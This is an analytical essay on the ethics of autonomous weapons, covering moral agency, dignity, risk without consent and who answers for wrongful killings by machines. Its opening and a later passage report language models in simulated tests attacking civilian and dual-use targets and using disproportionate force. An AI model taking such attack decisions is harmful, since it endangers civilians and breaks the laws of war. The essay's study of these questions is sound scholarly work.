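An engineer could combine a language model with something like Arkin's governor, so that the model proposed attacks and a list of fixed prohibitions blocked the plainly illegal ones. In Drinkall's simulation, where every target has a label, this would have prevented all the strikes on purely civilian targets. On a battlefield, the labels would have to come from sensors. The list would also do little about dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians and may or may not be lawful to attack. Drinkall's models attacked dual-use targets about 15 to 17 times per run. The list would also do little about disproportionate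 force, which made up 38% of the violations in WARBENCH, more than any other kind.

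## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill?

Even if an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war at least as well as a good soldier does, many people would think it wrong to let the weapon decide whom to kill. Philosophers who agree argue mainly that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, or that letting it decide violates human dignity. These arguments give a reason to avoid such weapons, but probably not one strong enough to outweigh saving many civilian lives. Supporters claim that the weapons would save civilian lives, but they have not yet shown this.

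### What makes something a moral agent

On the usual view in this debate, a moral agent has to understand what it is doing, form intentions and respond to reasons, so no present weapon qualifies. A soldier who holds fire because a child has walked into view can explain why, and can accept or dispute a comrade's criticism afterwards. A drone that holds fire in the same situation only because a classifier's score fell below a cut-off has not understood that a life was at stake.

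Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a much less demanding view of moral agency. They first choose a level of abstraction, roughly a list of the features one observes in a system. At that level, a system is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. A moral threshold then sets limits on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions stay within those limits, and evil if any action does not. A moral agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can also be moral agents.

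The Phalanx probably fails this test, because it searches for missiles and reacts to them but doesn't change its own rules. A drone that kept learning in the field could pass. If engineers froze its software before a mission, as careful testers would want, the drone would apparently stop being a moral agent until they unfroze it. This is odd, since the frozen drone could kill the same people. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also finds problems with how Floridi and Sanders use their three criteria.

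The thin view is still useful because an investigator can call a weapon's conduct bad without first deciding whether the weapon has a mind. But it gives little support for letting a machine decide to kill, because something can be an agent in this sense without being responsible for anything.

In 2006, the American philosopher James Moor proposed a scale that covers the range between these views. The weapons in the table are not his examples.

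| Moor's grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its operation has good or bad effects on people | An ordinary landmine |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its makers built safe behaviour into it | A mine that disarms itself after a month |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical rules and applies them to cases | Arkin's ethical governor, in a simulator |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and can justify them, which we usually take to involve consciousness, intentions and free will | An adult human being |

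Most weapons in service belong in the first two rows. Language models are harder to place because they can fluently justify a decision, but can often justify the opposite one as fluently.

Critics argue that if no weapon is a full moral agent, no weapon should make a decision that requires one. Defenders can reply that the people who send the weapon have already made the moral decision, so the weapon makes none. Bellaby opposes these weapons, but he too thinks that they act autonomously without having autonomy, because they cannot reject the ends that people gave them.

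### Rules and judgement

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for objections to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. They also hoped to find ones that would not apply to driverless cars.

One of their arguments, which draws on the philosopher John McDowell, is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of rules. A machine follows step-by-step instructions, so it could exercise moral judgement only if such a list existed. McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further, holding that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all. The ethical governor is a fair illustration of McDowell's point, since it spared the soldiers at a funeral only because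 their cemetery counted as a landmark.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that whether a killing is murder depends on intentions, rights and legitimacy. He doubts that any computer will be able to apply such concepts reliably in the foreseeable future, and adds that rules for distinguishing murder from other killing would not capture why murder is a great evil.

The obvious reply is that machines no longer need explicit rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a blog post on the paper, points out that a machine can infer its own principles from a large set of examples. It also mentions the more distant possibility of copying a human brain in silicon. Purves and his co-authors say that their claims, if correct, hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality", but the blog post objects that claims about what AI can never do tend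 to turn out false.

This reply has become stronger since 2015. In the WARBENCH tests, the best language models reached a lawful decision in about nine out of ten cases, without a written rule for each one. They may still fail in situations unlike anything in their training, which is roughly where McDowell expected written rules to fail. That would have to be tested, though, and Purves and his co-authors wanted an objection that did not depend on how well the technology worked.

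They could say that a trained model is itself a set of instructions, even if it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. But McDowell's argument concerns codes that a person could state and apply, so it's not obvious that moral judgement cannot be coded in this broader sense. If "code" means only rules that a person could state and apply, then a learned system doesn't need a code.

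### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues also argue that a machine cannot act for reasons, an objection that would apply even to a machine that always attacked the right targets. On one common account, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire. On another, it requires the ability to treat a fact as counting in favour of the act. They think artificial intelligence meets neither requirement.

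To show why this matters, Purves and his co-authors imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and wants to murder its members. When an army made up mostly of that group invades his country, he enlists and kills as many of the invaders as he can. He obeys every rule about civilians and prisoners, but hatred is his only reason for killing. Most of us feel that something is wrong with what he does. They also imagine a sociopath who follows the rules without being moved by any moral consideration. Armies cannot screen out every such person, but deliberately recruiting a whole army of them would be wrong, and Purves and his co-authors think that adopting autonomous weapons as a policy would be similar.

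The laws of war, however, mostly govern what soldiers do, and only sometimes why they do it. The man in the example has broken none of them. We can say that he acted rightly but is still a bad man, which explains much of our discomfort. A machine has no moral character, so the discomfort does not obviously carry over to it.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) reverses the argument by comparing machines with real soldiers. Ordinary soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, whereas a machine cannot act for the wrong ones. The paper concludes that the machine is morally preferable on that basis, and that soldiers' reasons would justify preferring them only if we assumed an idealised picture of soldiers.

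This reply goes too far. Suppose that soldiers kill for the right reasons in 90 of every 100 cases and out of hatred in the other ten. A machine would have no reasons in any of the 100, so anyone who prefers it must care more about avoiding hatred in the ten than about keeping the right reasons in the ninety. Some people will, but the comparison doesn't require them to. Good motives also have practical effects, since they lead some soldiers to refuse unlawful orders or to spare people they could lawfully kill. And a commander motivated by hatred may still use a machine to carry out his plans, even though the machine cannot hate.

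A more promising view seems to be that the people who deploy the weapon supply the reasons for its attacks. When an officer fires a missile at a headquarters, the relevant reasons are the officer's. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon can also have good reasons, such as stopping an invasion with the least harm to civilians.

Purves and his co-authors would answer that the missile did not choose its target and the autonomous weapon does. They accept the awkward consequence that a smart landmine able to recognise and spare civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the smart mine chooses whom to kill. They add that the smart mine's other advantages might outweigh this objection. That is surely right, but it also suggests that the objection is not very strong.

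Whether an officer has a reason for each attack depends on the weapon's task. If a drone attacks tanks in one valley for twenty minutes, the officer could give the same good reason for destroying any tank it found there. But if it spends a month deciding who in a province counts as a fighter, the officer may have no reason that concerns the particular man it kills. The argument from reasons is therefore much stronger against weapons with broad tasks than against autonomous weapons in general.

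### Dignity

Many opponents care most about how the targeted person is treated. Peter Asaro wrote in 2012 that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life", because morality, dignity, justice and law all forbid it. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that such a weapon reduces people to data. Nobody deliberates about whether this person has to die, and the victim has no one to appeal to.

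Sparrow grounds this idea in the work of Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that even in war we must treat our enemies as persons. Nagel held that whatever one does to someone intentionally "must be aimed at him as a subject", and that he should be able to recognise that it was. A soldier may shoot an enemy because that enemy is fighting him. When the soldier checks that his target is a combatant, he acknowledges that the target might have had a right not to be shot. So the duty of distinction both limits the number of deaths and preserves a moral relationship between the two people.

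An autonomous weapon may apply the same distinction more accurately, but Sparrow thinks the relationship is missing, because in some sense nobody has decided that this person should die. This version of the argument applies even if the weapon makes no mistakes, and it covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

But an artillery crew never sees the people it kills, and a landmine may kill someone nobody has thought about for years. Critics who call killing by machine undignified need to explain how it differs from killing by shell or mine. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing.

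Sparrow concedes that his argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, the commander stands in much the same relationship to the victim as an artillery officer does. This is a difficulty for critics who hold the demanding view of agency, because the more they insist that a weapon cannot really decide anything, the more it looks like a tool used by a person who can.

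An autonomous weapon that hunts people does seem to differ from a shell in one way, because a shell kills whoever is at the place the gunner aimed at, while the weapon examines each person and selects which ones to attack. A human who did this would owe each person some attention, which the machine cannot give. But the selection could also spare civilians whom a shell would kill, so it may make the weapon better for nearly everyone in the street even if it makes it worse for dignity.

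Skerker and his co-authors look for the difference in an implied contract between soldiers. In their account, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. A commander who passes this permission to a machine breaks the contract. This would explain why enemy soldiers have a complaint, but it is hard to know what soldiers have implicitly agreed to. Most never agreed to face mines or artillery either, except in the sense that they knew their enemies had them.

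### Disgust and convention

If the robot is only a tool, Sparrow's argument rests on convention. Whether an act is disrespectful depends partly on what a society takes it to express, and many people take killing by robot to express contempt. He thinks this is enough to support a ban. The position has some merit, since customs about how to treat the dead also vary, yet armies still have good reason not to mutilate enemy corpses.

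Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. They take seriously the special horror of being hunted by a robot, which they compare to an ancient fear of predators. Some people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human to a lower risk of being killed by a machine. But they expect the horror to fade as robots become common, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. Artillery may once have seemed a disrespectful way to kill, but only someone nostalgic for chivalry would now object to it for that reason.

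The comparison with artillery is better than the one with supermarkets, where the worst possible error is a wrong bill. But people getting used to a practice does not show that it was harmless, since they have got used to some very bad ones. Simpson and Müller's prediction about people's feelings may be correct, but it would not show whether those feelings were right.

Two papers in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, a collection edited by Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023), take up these arguments. In one, Richard Dean considers whether armies should forgo autonomous weapons out of respect for public attitudes. He thinks these attitudes give armies a fairly weak reason for restraint, which more direct concerns about people's dignity can override. This seems fair. If autonomous weapons would save civilians' lives, the poll in which three in five people opposed them would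 be a poor reason to forgo them, though it might justify a public debate before a democracy buys them.

In the other paper, Leonard Kahn (not the Kahn who surveyed the West Point cadets) understands dignity as a high moral status that humans have, partly because they can govern their own lives. He grants that primitive autonomous weapons can violate dignity, since they may attack people who have chosen not to fight, but he denies that every autonomous weapon must violate it.

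Kahn's main example concerns an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but the officer also has advanced autonomous weapons that would very rarely do so. Kahn thinks dignity permits using the machines, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent mass atrocities. In a further version, the officer has well-behaved soldiers, but the machines are better still at telling civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks that, other things being equal, the officer must still choose the machines.

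Kahn then allows that death by machine might express contempt for the people killed. He imagines a university that sends a robot to kill disease-carrying vermin in a derelict building. Few people would object, but many would if the robot were killing human beings, perhaps because that seems to equate them with vermin. Kahn replies that some violations of dignity, such as torture and enslavement, are basic because they undermine a person's ability to lead a self-directed life. Preventing these, he argues, takes priority over preventing lesser violations. He thinks that failing to protect civilians as well as one could is probably a basic violation, while expressing contempt for enemy combatants is more plausibly a lesser one.

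Kahn admits to stating this ranking "rather dogmatically", and a critic could question where he places the combatants in it, since they are killed. But they would also be killed if soldiers attacked. Using the machine adds contempt, if there is any, while sparing civilians whom a less careful attack by soldiers would kill. When that is the choice, Kahn seems right that dignity itself favours the machine.

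### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

The opposing case rests on Arkin's prediction, which he has defended for many years, that robots could do better than soldiers even if they weren't perfect. As Sparrow summarises it, robots could take greater risks to be sure of a target, because their destruction would matter little. They would also have better sensors and feel no fear or anger, and they need not share the biases that lead people to see what they expect.

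Other supporters draw different conclusions from this prospect. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing the weapons and not to ban them now, but it does not claim that armies should use them all things considered. The philosopher MacIntosh goes further and argues that using them would be morally appropriate in many conditions.

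According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Arkin bases his low opinion of human conduct mainly on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About one in ten soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians by hitting them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

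These answers are alarming, and they make it hard to argue against machines by comparing them with an ideal soldier. But the survey covered one country's forces in one war, and hitting a civilian is not the same as killing one. It shows that there is room for improvement, but not that a machine would improve anything. Removing anger would also do little for the many civilians who die because someone calm bombed the wrong building, or bombed the right one knowing that civilians were nearby.

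Part of the expected benefit doesn't require autonomy either. The crew of a Reaper drone are in no danger from the people they watch, so they too can wait and look again. Autonomy's own benefits are only those it adds to remote control, such as freedom from boredom and the desire for revenge. A robot that doesn't fear destruction will wait before firing only if its owners program it to, and they could just as easily use its expendability to attack more recklessly.

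The evidence for machines is better for some tasks than for others. Sparrow accepts that existing systems can reliably tell military from civilian objects in air combat, under water and against tanks in a limited area, and that autonomous weapons might outdo people there. This does little for the humanitarian case, because most of those places have few civilians to save. Autonomous weapons could save the most civilian lives in towns, but Sparrow thought in 2016 that machines would not be good enough there for the foreseeable future. Vals AI's recent test of models on drone images is not very reassuring either.

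Even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians in each battle, they might not reduce deaths overall. Both supporters and opponents worry that governments will go to war more readily if they can send machines. A weapon that killed 30% fewer civilians per operation would not reduce total civilian deaths if it led to about 43% more operations.

### Risk without consent

Even if machines reduced civilian deaths, armies might still be wrong to use them, because saving more lives doesn't always justify endangering particular people. Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons without assuming that only the total number of deaths matters. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death that a government can change.

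| Policy | Risk that people face | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |
| Cut everyone's risk to a quarter | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

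Suppose one policy would halve everyone's risk of death, and another would cause even fewer deaths by shifting the risk onto a minority. The second policy seems wrong, because a million people would face five times their original danger for the sake of the rest. Critics say that armies shift risk in the same way when they use killer robots, since they protect their own soldiers by exposing foreign civilians, who never agreed to it, to a new kind of danger.

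Simpson and Müller answer that the robots would be more like the policy that protects half the people completely. The army's soldiers would face no risk, and the civilians would face less than from human troops. Similarly, a dam creates a new danger for the villagers below, who may drown if it bursts, but they are better off if floods used to drown more of them. It would be fairer to reduce everyone's risk equally, but robots can't do that, and it would be perverse to refuse an improvement for everyone because some people gain more.

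They conclude that an army may use killer robots only if the robots endanger civilians less than an all-human force would and the risk is as low as technology allows. They leave open how often robots will meet the first condition, but they expect some to, such as robots that attack armoured vehicles crossing a border, or pick-up trucks with mounted guns in areas where Islamic State fighters operate.

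A robot might kill fewer civilians on average than soldiers do and still be more dangerous to farmers who carry pipes or irrigation equipment in their pick-ups. Those farmers would be like the minority onto whom the government shifted risk. Simpson and Müller hold that precautions must aim at the safety of each affected person, so they should require a robot to be no more dangerous than soldiers to any identifiable group of civilians, which is much harder to test than an average.

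A villager might also object to comparing robots with human troops, because to her the alternative to robots is the foreign army staying at home. Sparrow makes a similar objection to people who cite civilians' preference for drones. He says the civilians are choosing between two threats from the same army, so their consent is coerced. If the army has no right to be there, killing fewer people does not make its attacks permissible. But the army still has a reason to choose the less deadly weapon, and the villager has a reason to hope it will.

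### Would the objections survive?

Suppose the prediction came true. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and makes mistakes of fact. A machine with no moral judgement picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, using the soldier instead of the machine would mean 15 more wrongful attacks. Purves and colleagues think the lack of right reasons counts seriously against every such weapon, but they accept that this objection could be outweighed if the machines were significantly better. It would still count, but it would settle the question only when soldiers and machines performed about equally well.

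Sparrow objects to settling the question by comparing death counts. Even if soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, he says, that does not excuse a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians. We can demand that soldiers never kill civilians this way, even though some will. In his view, sending a machine that we expect to break the rules is defensible only if the number of deaths is all that matters.

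His point holds for murder and carelessness, but some wrongful attacks are neither. We can demand that a soldier never knowingly shoot a civilian, but not that he never mistake a civilian for a fighter, and armies send soldiers into battle knowing that some will make this mistake. A machine's errors are usually more like such mistakes than like murder. If its owners have tested it carefully and it makes fewer of these mistakes than soldiers do, it is hard to see why they should have to meet a standard of perfection that human armies do not.

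Even then, armies would not necessarily have a duty to let machines decide, because they could require a person and a machine to agree before any attack. Suppose the person would approve one wrongful attack in five and the machine one in twenty. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve only one wrongful attack in a hundred. A person would also have considered every victim, which answers most of the objection from dignity. Sparrow criticises designs in which the machine refers only hard cases to a human, because recognising a hard case already takes moral judgement. Requiring agreement on every attack avoids that problem.

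The real figure would be worse than one in a hundred, because people tend to defer to machines and because smoke or darkness can mislead both the person and the machine. The army would also miss some lawful targets, and it could not use this method when missiles were seconds away or the enemy had jammed the link. The limitation hardly matters morally in the case of missiles, since a gun that shoots down a missile does not decide to kill anyone. The difficult case is a weapon that hunts people while out of contact with its operators. To claim a duty to use such a weapon, supporters would have to show that it would spare more civilians than sending soldiers, using remotely piloted drones, or waiting until a person could look at the target.

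## Who answers for a wrongful killing by a machine?

When an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills someone, the people who built, tested or deployed it can often fairly be held responsible. Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently independent machine would leave a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Such gaps are possible but probably rarer than the argument suggests. A state can owe compensation for a death even if no individual deserves blame.

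### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only for what they can control. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions pass control from the maker to the user. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible because you knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

Machines that learn during use don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias allows that a manufacturer who failed to warn of the dangers might be responsible for selling such lifts at all.

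Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extends the argument to war. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. His reasons are that we owe our enemies at least this much respect and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds that war crimes will multiply if courts have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in ordinary war are nobody's fault, but he thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to answer for the deaths it causes.

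In his example, an unmanned aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled surrender. The aircraft attacked deliberately, for a reason of its own, and not because it misread the signal. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that it might have done so because it knew of a recent surrender that had turned out to be a trick. Suppose nobody foresaw that it would respond to that incident by killing people who surrendered.

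The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they designed it to make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

The commander could be held responsible because he knew the risk when he sent the aircraft out, just as armies hold an artillery officer responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence its actions without determining them.

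The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires real suffering. But if a machine could suffer, sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. Simpson makes the same point about robots with good motives.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to answer for what they do. His argument is about machines that act on something like beliefs and values of their own, not present weapons. In 2007 he thought existing weapons were still like other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray, and the same seems true of the Harpy today.

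### What the commander could foresee

A natural reply is that the commander is answerable for taking the risk, even if he could not predict the particular killing. Suppose tests suggest that a weapon will attack someone it shouldn't on one mission in 200. A commander who sends it on 400 missions cannot know which of them will go wrong, but there is about an 87% chance that at least one will. If that risk was unjustified, he is to blame for taking it.

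Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller think Kony and his lieutenants are obviously responsible for the killings those children carried out, and that the children's partial independence does not excuse the adults at all.

Kony is a slightly loaded example, because he wanted unjust killings. Simpson and Müller's other example, a learner driver, is better. It is negligent to let a learner drive alone, even if he can nearly drive. An army that deploys a nearly competent weapon is negligent in the same way.

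But suppose the aircraft had passed every reasonable test before it bombed the column. The commander would then be more like someone who lends a car to a licensed driver. Unlike a driver who runs someone over, though, the aircraft can't answer for the bombing.

Simpson and Müller accept that such a gap exists and point out that ordinary engineering creates it too. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a specified load and amount of rain. If it collapses in a once-in-300-years rainstorm, the deaths may be nobody's fault, since building a stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses.

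They also distinguish responsibility from blame. Suppose an anti-malaria drug causes hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, and that rate is acceptable. The company that sells it is still responsible for the hallucinations, because it knew they could happen, but it is not necessarily to blame. Similarly, an army could owe a dead soldier's family an explanation and compensation even if nobody deserved punishment.

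This seems the right way to describe killings that happen despite proper care. It also narrows the disagreement with Sparrow, who already accepts that accidents can be blameless. The remaining dispute is over how often an army could send out such a weapon with proper care and still be surprised by what it did. If that happened often, the army would soon have evidence that the weapon was unsafe, and its commanders could no longer claim to be surprised.

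The Gradient objects that we would not treat human soldiers this way. If a well-trained soldier murdered prisoners, it would be absurd to respond only that his battalion's crime rate was acceptably low. That is true, but only because the soldier can answer for the murder himself. A machine that can choose as he does may be able to answer for its killings too, but an attack by a machine that can't is more like the collapse of a bridge.

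*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument, on the grounds that it assumes an incoherent idea of the weapon. That charge may go too far, since children do make choices they cannot fully answer for. But it is fair to ask why we should expect a machine to be like a child in this way.

### Tracing the act to people

*Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018), a US Army Research Laboratory note, argues that a person is accountable for a robot's behaviour if he had a fair chance to foresee the moral problem and could have chosen an alternative. Under this test, a person can be accountable for an attack that nobody foresaw, if he could have foreseen it and acted differently.

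Their example is a convoy of driverless trucks in Iraq, where insurgents are known to stop convoys in order to ambush them. A young man steps into the road and a truck hits him. Who is accountable depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who is accountable |
|---|---|
| A sudden dust storm hid the man | Nobody |
| The truck failed to detect him in expected conditions | Those who set up the operation |
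| The designers had not disclosed the sensors' limits | The designers, along with any others at fault |
| The truck's message about the accident confused the crew | Possibly those who designed the procedures and training |

In the case of the surrendering column, investigators would ask who let the aircraft learn from reports of earlier battles, and whether anyone had tested how it behaved after a false surrender, which a competent tester might well have thought to do. Much of the apparent gap in responsibility could then turn out to be ordinary negligence by several people.

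This kind of tracing needs good records, and St Amant and colleagues mention a proposal to give robots something like an aircraft's flight recorder. They don't say how to decide how much blame each person deserves. Wood's proposal to give each system a handler would make it easier to identify at least one person, but it would be wrong to stop at the handler if the fault lay in the design.

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility to several people. Patrick Taylor Smith, in the collection edited by Lucas and colleagues, suggests a form of collective responsibility. These proposals fit how armies work, because no single person buys, tests, programs and launches a weapon. An organisation can also be at fault when none of its members did anything very wrong, for example if each department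 assumed that another had tested for false surrenders.

People can share responsibility without each being less responsible. If ten people knowingly approve a dangerous weapon, each can be fully to blame for approving it. But organisations often treat each person as having only a tenth of the blame, so no one loses their job.

Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever the robots do. This would give victims' families someone to hold responsible, and a general who had signed might ask harder questions before launch. It's also less unfair than choosing a culprit afterwards, because the person who signed agreed to it.

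A signature can make someone liable to pay, resign or explain, much as a guarantor can agree to repay another person's loan, but it cannot make him guilty of murder. If the general took every precaution, sending him to prison for the bombing would punish an innocent man, even though he agreed to it.

### Should we punish the machine?

The Gradient defends the option that most writers dismiss. It argues that a robot able to work among people would have to respond to criticism, because people's behaviour is too varied for fixed rules and criticism is one of the main ways that people learn. It therefore proposes that engineers build in "machine guilt", a state that represents what the robot did wrong and how serious it was, and makes the robot revise its judgements. The score in Arkin's ethical adaptor is a primitive version of this state.

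The essay claims that a robot like this would deserve blame within the area it was trained for. It could do wrong, admit it and tell its critics what it was changing. The robot would feel no pain, so disabling or destroying it might not strictly be punishment, but it could still express condemnation and teach the robot and other machines not to repeat the act. The lack of pain would even be an advantage, since we would get the benefits of punishment without the suffering.

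Suppose the army disabled the aircraft that bombed the column, and the aircraft revised its judgements in response. That might protect the next people who tried to surrender, but it would do little for the victims' families if the officers who approved the aircraft were never questioned.

St Amant and colleagues raise two further difficulties. The first is that a robot may distinguish right from wrong without caring about either, so the only real way to hold it to account is to change its program. The second is that if one of the army's 500 identical aircraft bombs someone, engineers will want to correct them all. This is sensible maintenance, but it is a strange form of justice because the other 499 are corrected for what they might have done.

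The Gradient concedes that engineers could build robots that revised their judgements without punishment, as soon as someone told them they had done wrong. Punishing such robots would seem to be mostly a ceremony for people's benefit. This possibility is a good reason to build machines that respond to criticism, but a weaker reason to hold them responsible for deaths.

### Moral, criminal and state responsibility

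So far the dispute has mostly been about moral responsibility. Legal responsibility involves different questions, and a gap in one kind of responsibility need not mean a gap in another.

Criminal liability is the hardest to establish. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, war crimes generally require intent and knowledge. A commander who expected the aircraft to spare soldiers who surrendered would probably not be guilty of killing them, even if he had been careless about testing. National law may go further, since many military codes punish neglect of duty. An officer who knew the aircraft bombed people who surrendered, and sent it against troops likely to surrender, would have a much weaker defence.

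Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Lawmakers wrote this rule for human subordinates. If the aircraft cannot commit a crime, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. Courts or legislators could extend the rule to machines, but calling a weapon a subordinate might help the commander, who could then say that it disobeyed him.

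The Gradient reports that the philosopher John Danaher has raised the option of making commanding officers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. This would close the gap in criminal liability by definition, and it might make officers more cautious. But it would also punish people for what they could not control, which Sparrow objects to. Strict liability seems easier to justify when the penalty is compensation rather than prison.

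A state can be responsible for a wrongful killing whether or not a guilty person is found. Under international law, it answers for the conduct of its armed forces, even when soldiers exceed their orders, and it would be very odd if a state could escape this responsibility by using machines. If its aircraft bombed soldiers who had clearly surrendered, the state would very probably have broken the law and would owe reparation, such as compensation and an apology.

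It is hard to make a state pay for a wrongful killing, because international courts usually need its consent to hear a case against it, and foreign courts often grant it immunity. These obstacles also protect states whose human soldiers kill unlawfully. For most victims, the obstacles probably matter more than any gap in responsibility that autonomy creates.

### The moral crumple zone

The wrong person may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, an operator may absorb the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame, although a control-room light had misleadingly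 suggested that a valve was closed.

A soldier who supervises an autonomous weapon could easily be blamed for a killing he had little chance to prevent. An army might give him a stop button, five seconds to use it and a screen that shows only the weapon's conclusions. If he failed to press the button, the army could say that a human had been in control. The Patriot missile crews of 2003 were in much the same situation, and some accounts of their accidents dwell on the crews' automation bias.

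Sparrow saw a similar problem for pilots whose displays use AI to mark other aircraft as friends or enemies. A pilot who relies on a false marking makes the final decision to fire, but he bases it on information he cannot check. The person who approves an attack may therefore not deserve the blame for a mistake.

Investigators should ask what the operator knew, how long he had to act and whether he could realistically have stopped the attack. They should ask the same questions about the people who designed his job. A junior operator is the easiest person to identify, but he usually has the least say over which weapons the army buys and how it uses them.

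### Whom people blame

Danaher thinks people will still want to punish someone after a robot kills. If they don't find the robot a satisfying target, they may look for a scapegoat among its programmers or manufacturers. Whether they would is partly an empirical question.

Malle and his colleagues tested how people judge humans and machines that face the same choice. In the three surveys in *AI in the Sky* (2019), participants read about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the strike would risk a child's life, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. An AI system, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot had to decide.

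Of those asked, 72% were comfortable judging the AI system morally and 51% the drone. These participants held the machines and the pilot to the same norm, and more than 80% said that each should launch the strike. But the difference in how they blamed humans and machines depended on whether the strike went ahead. Malle and his colleagues suggest that people more readily see a pilot as part of a military organisation whose orders can justify his actions.

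In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) summarise this and related research and also conclude that many people are willing to judge machines morally. Still, nearly half the participants were not comfortable judging the drone, so the comparison describes only those who were. Most participants also approved of the strike, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would react to the bombing of soldiers who had surrendered.

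People also hold robots accountable in less serious situations. The Gradient describes an experiment in which participants had to find seven objects. Everyone found more, but a robot called Robovie insisted they had found only five. Experimenters secretly controlled the robot, but 71% of participants thought it was working by itself. Afterwards, 65% held it at least somewhat accountable for the mistake, while nobody held a vending machine accountable.

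The essay takes this as a sign that punishing robots could satisfy people's wish for retribution. But people's willingness to blame a machine is not evidence that it deserves the blame. Even if punishing robots did satisfy that wish, the result might not be good, because an army could destroy a robot in public and meet the demand for punishment before anyone had asked who approved the weapon.

### Operators who feel responsible

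Whatever a court decides, the person who launched the weapon may blame himself and suffer moral injury. This is lasting damage to someone's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates his deepest moral beliefs. It can involve guilt, shame, loss of trust and suicide. Researchers usually distinguish it from post-traumatic stress disorder, which has more to do with fear.

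Some writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury because fewer soldiers would have to kill. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, replies that this assumes operators will feel little responsibility for what their weapons do. He argues that people in human-machine teams may become morally "enmeshed" with the machine. He draws on the philosopher Bruno Latour, who treated a chimpanzee and the stick it uses to reach a banana as a single system. Alexander thinks a Marine may feel a similar unity with his rifle, and perhaps with an autonomous weapon.

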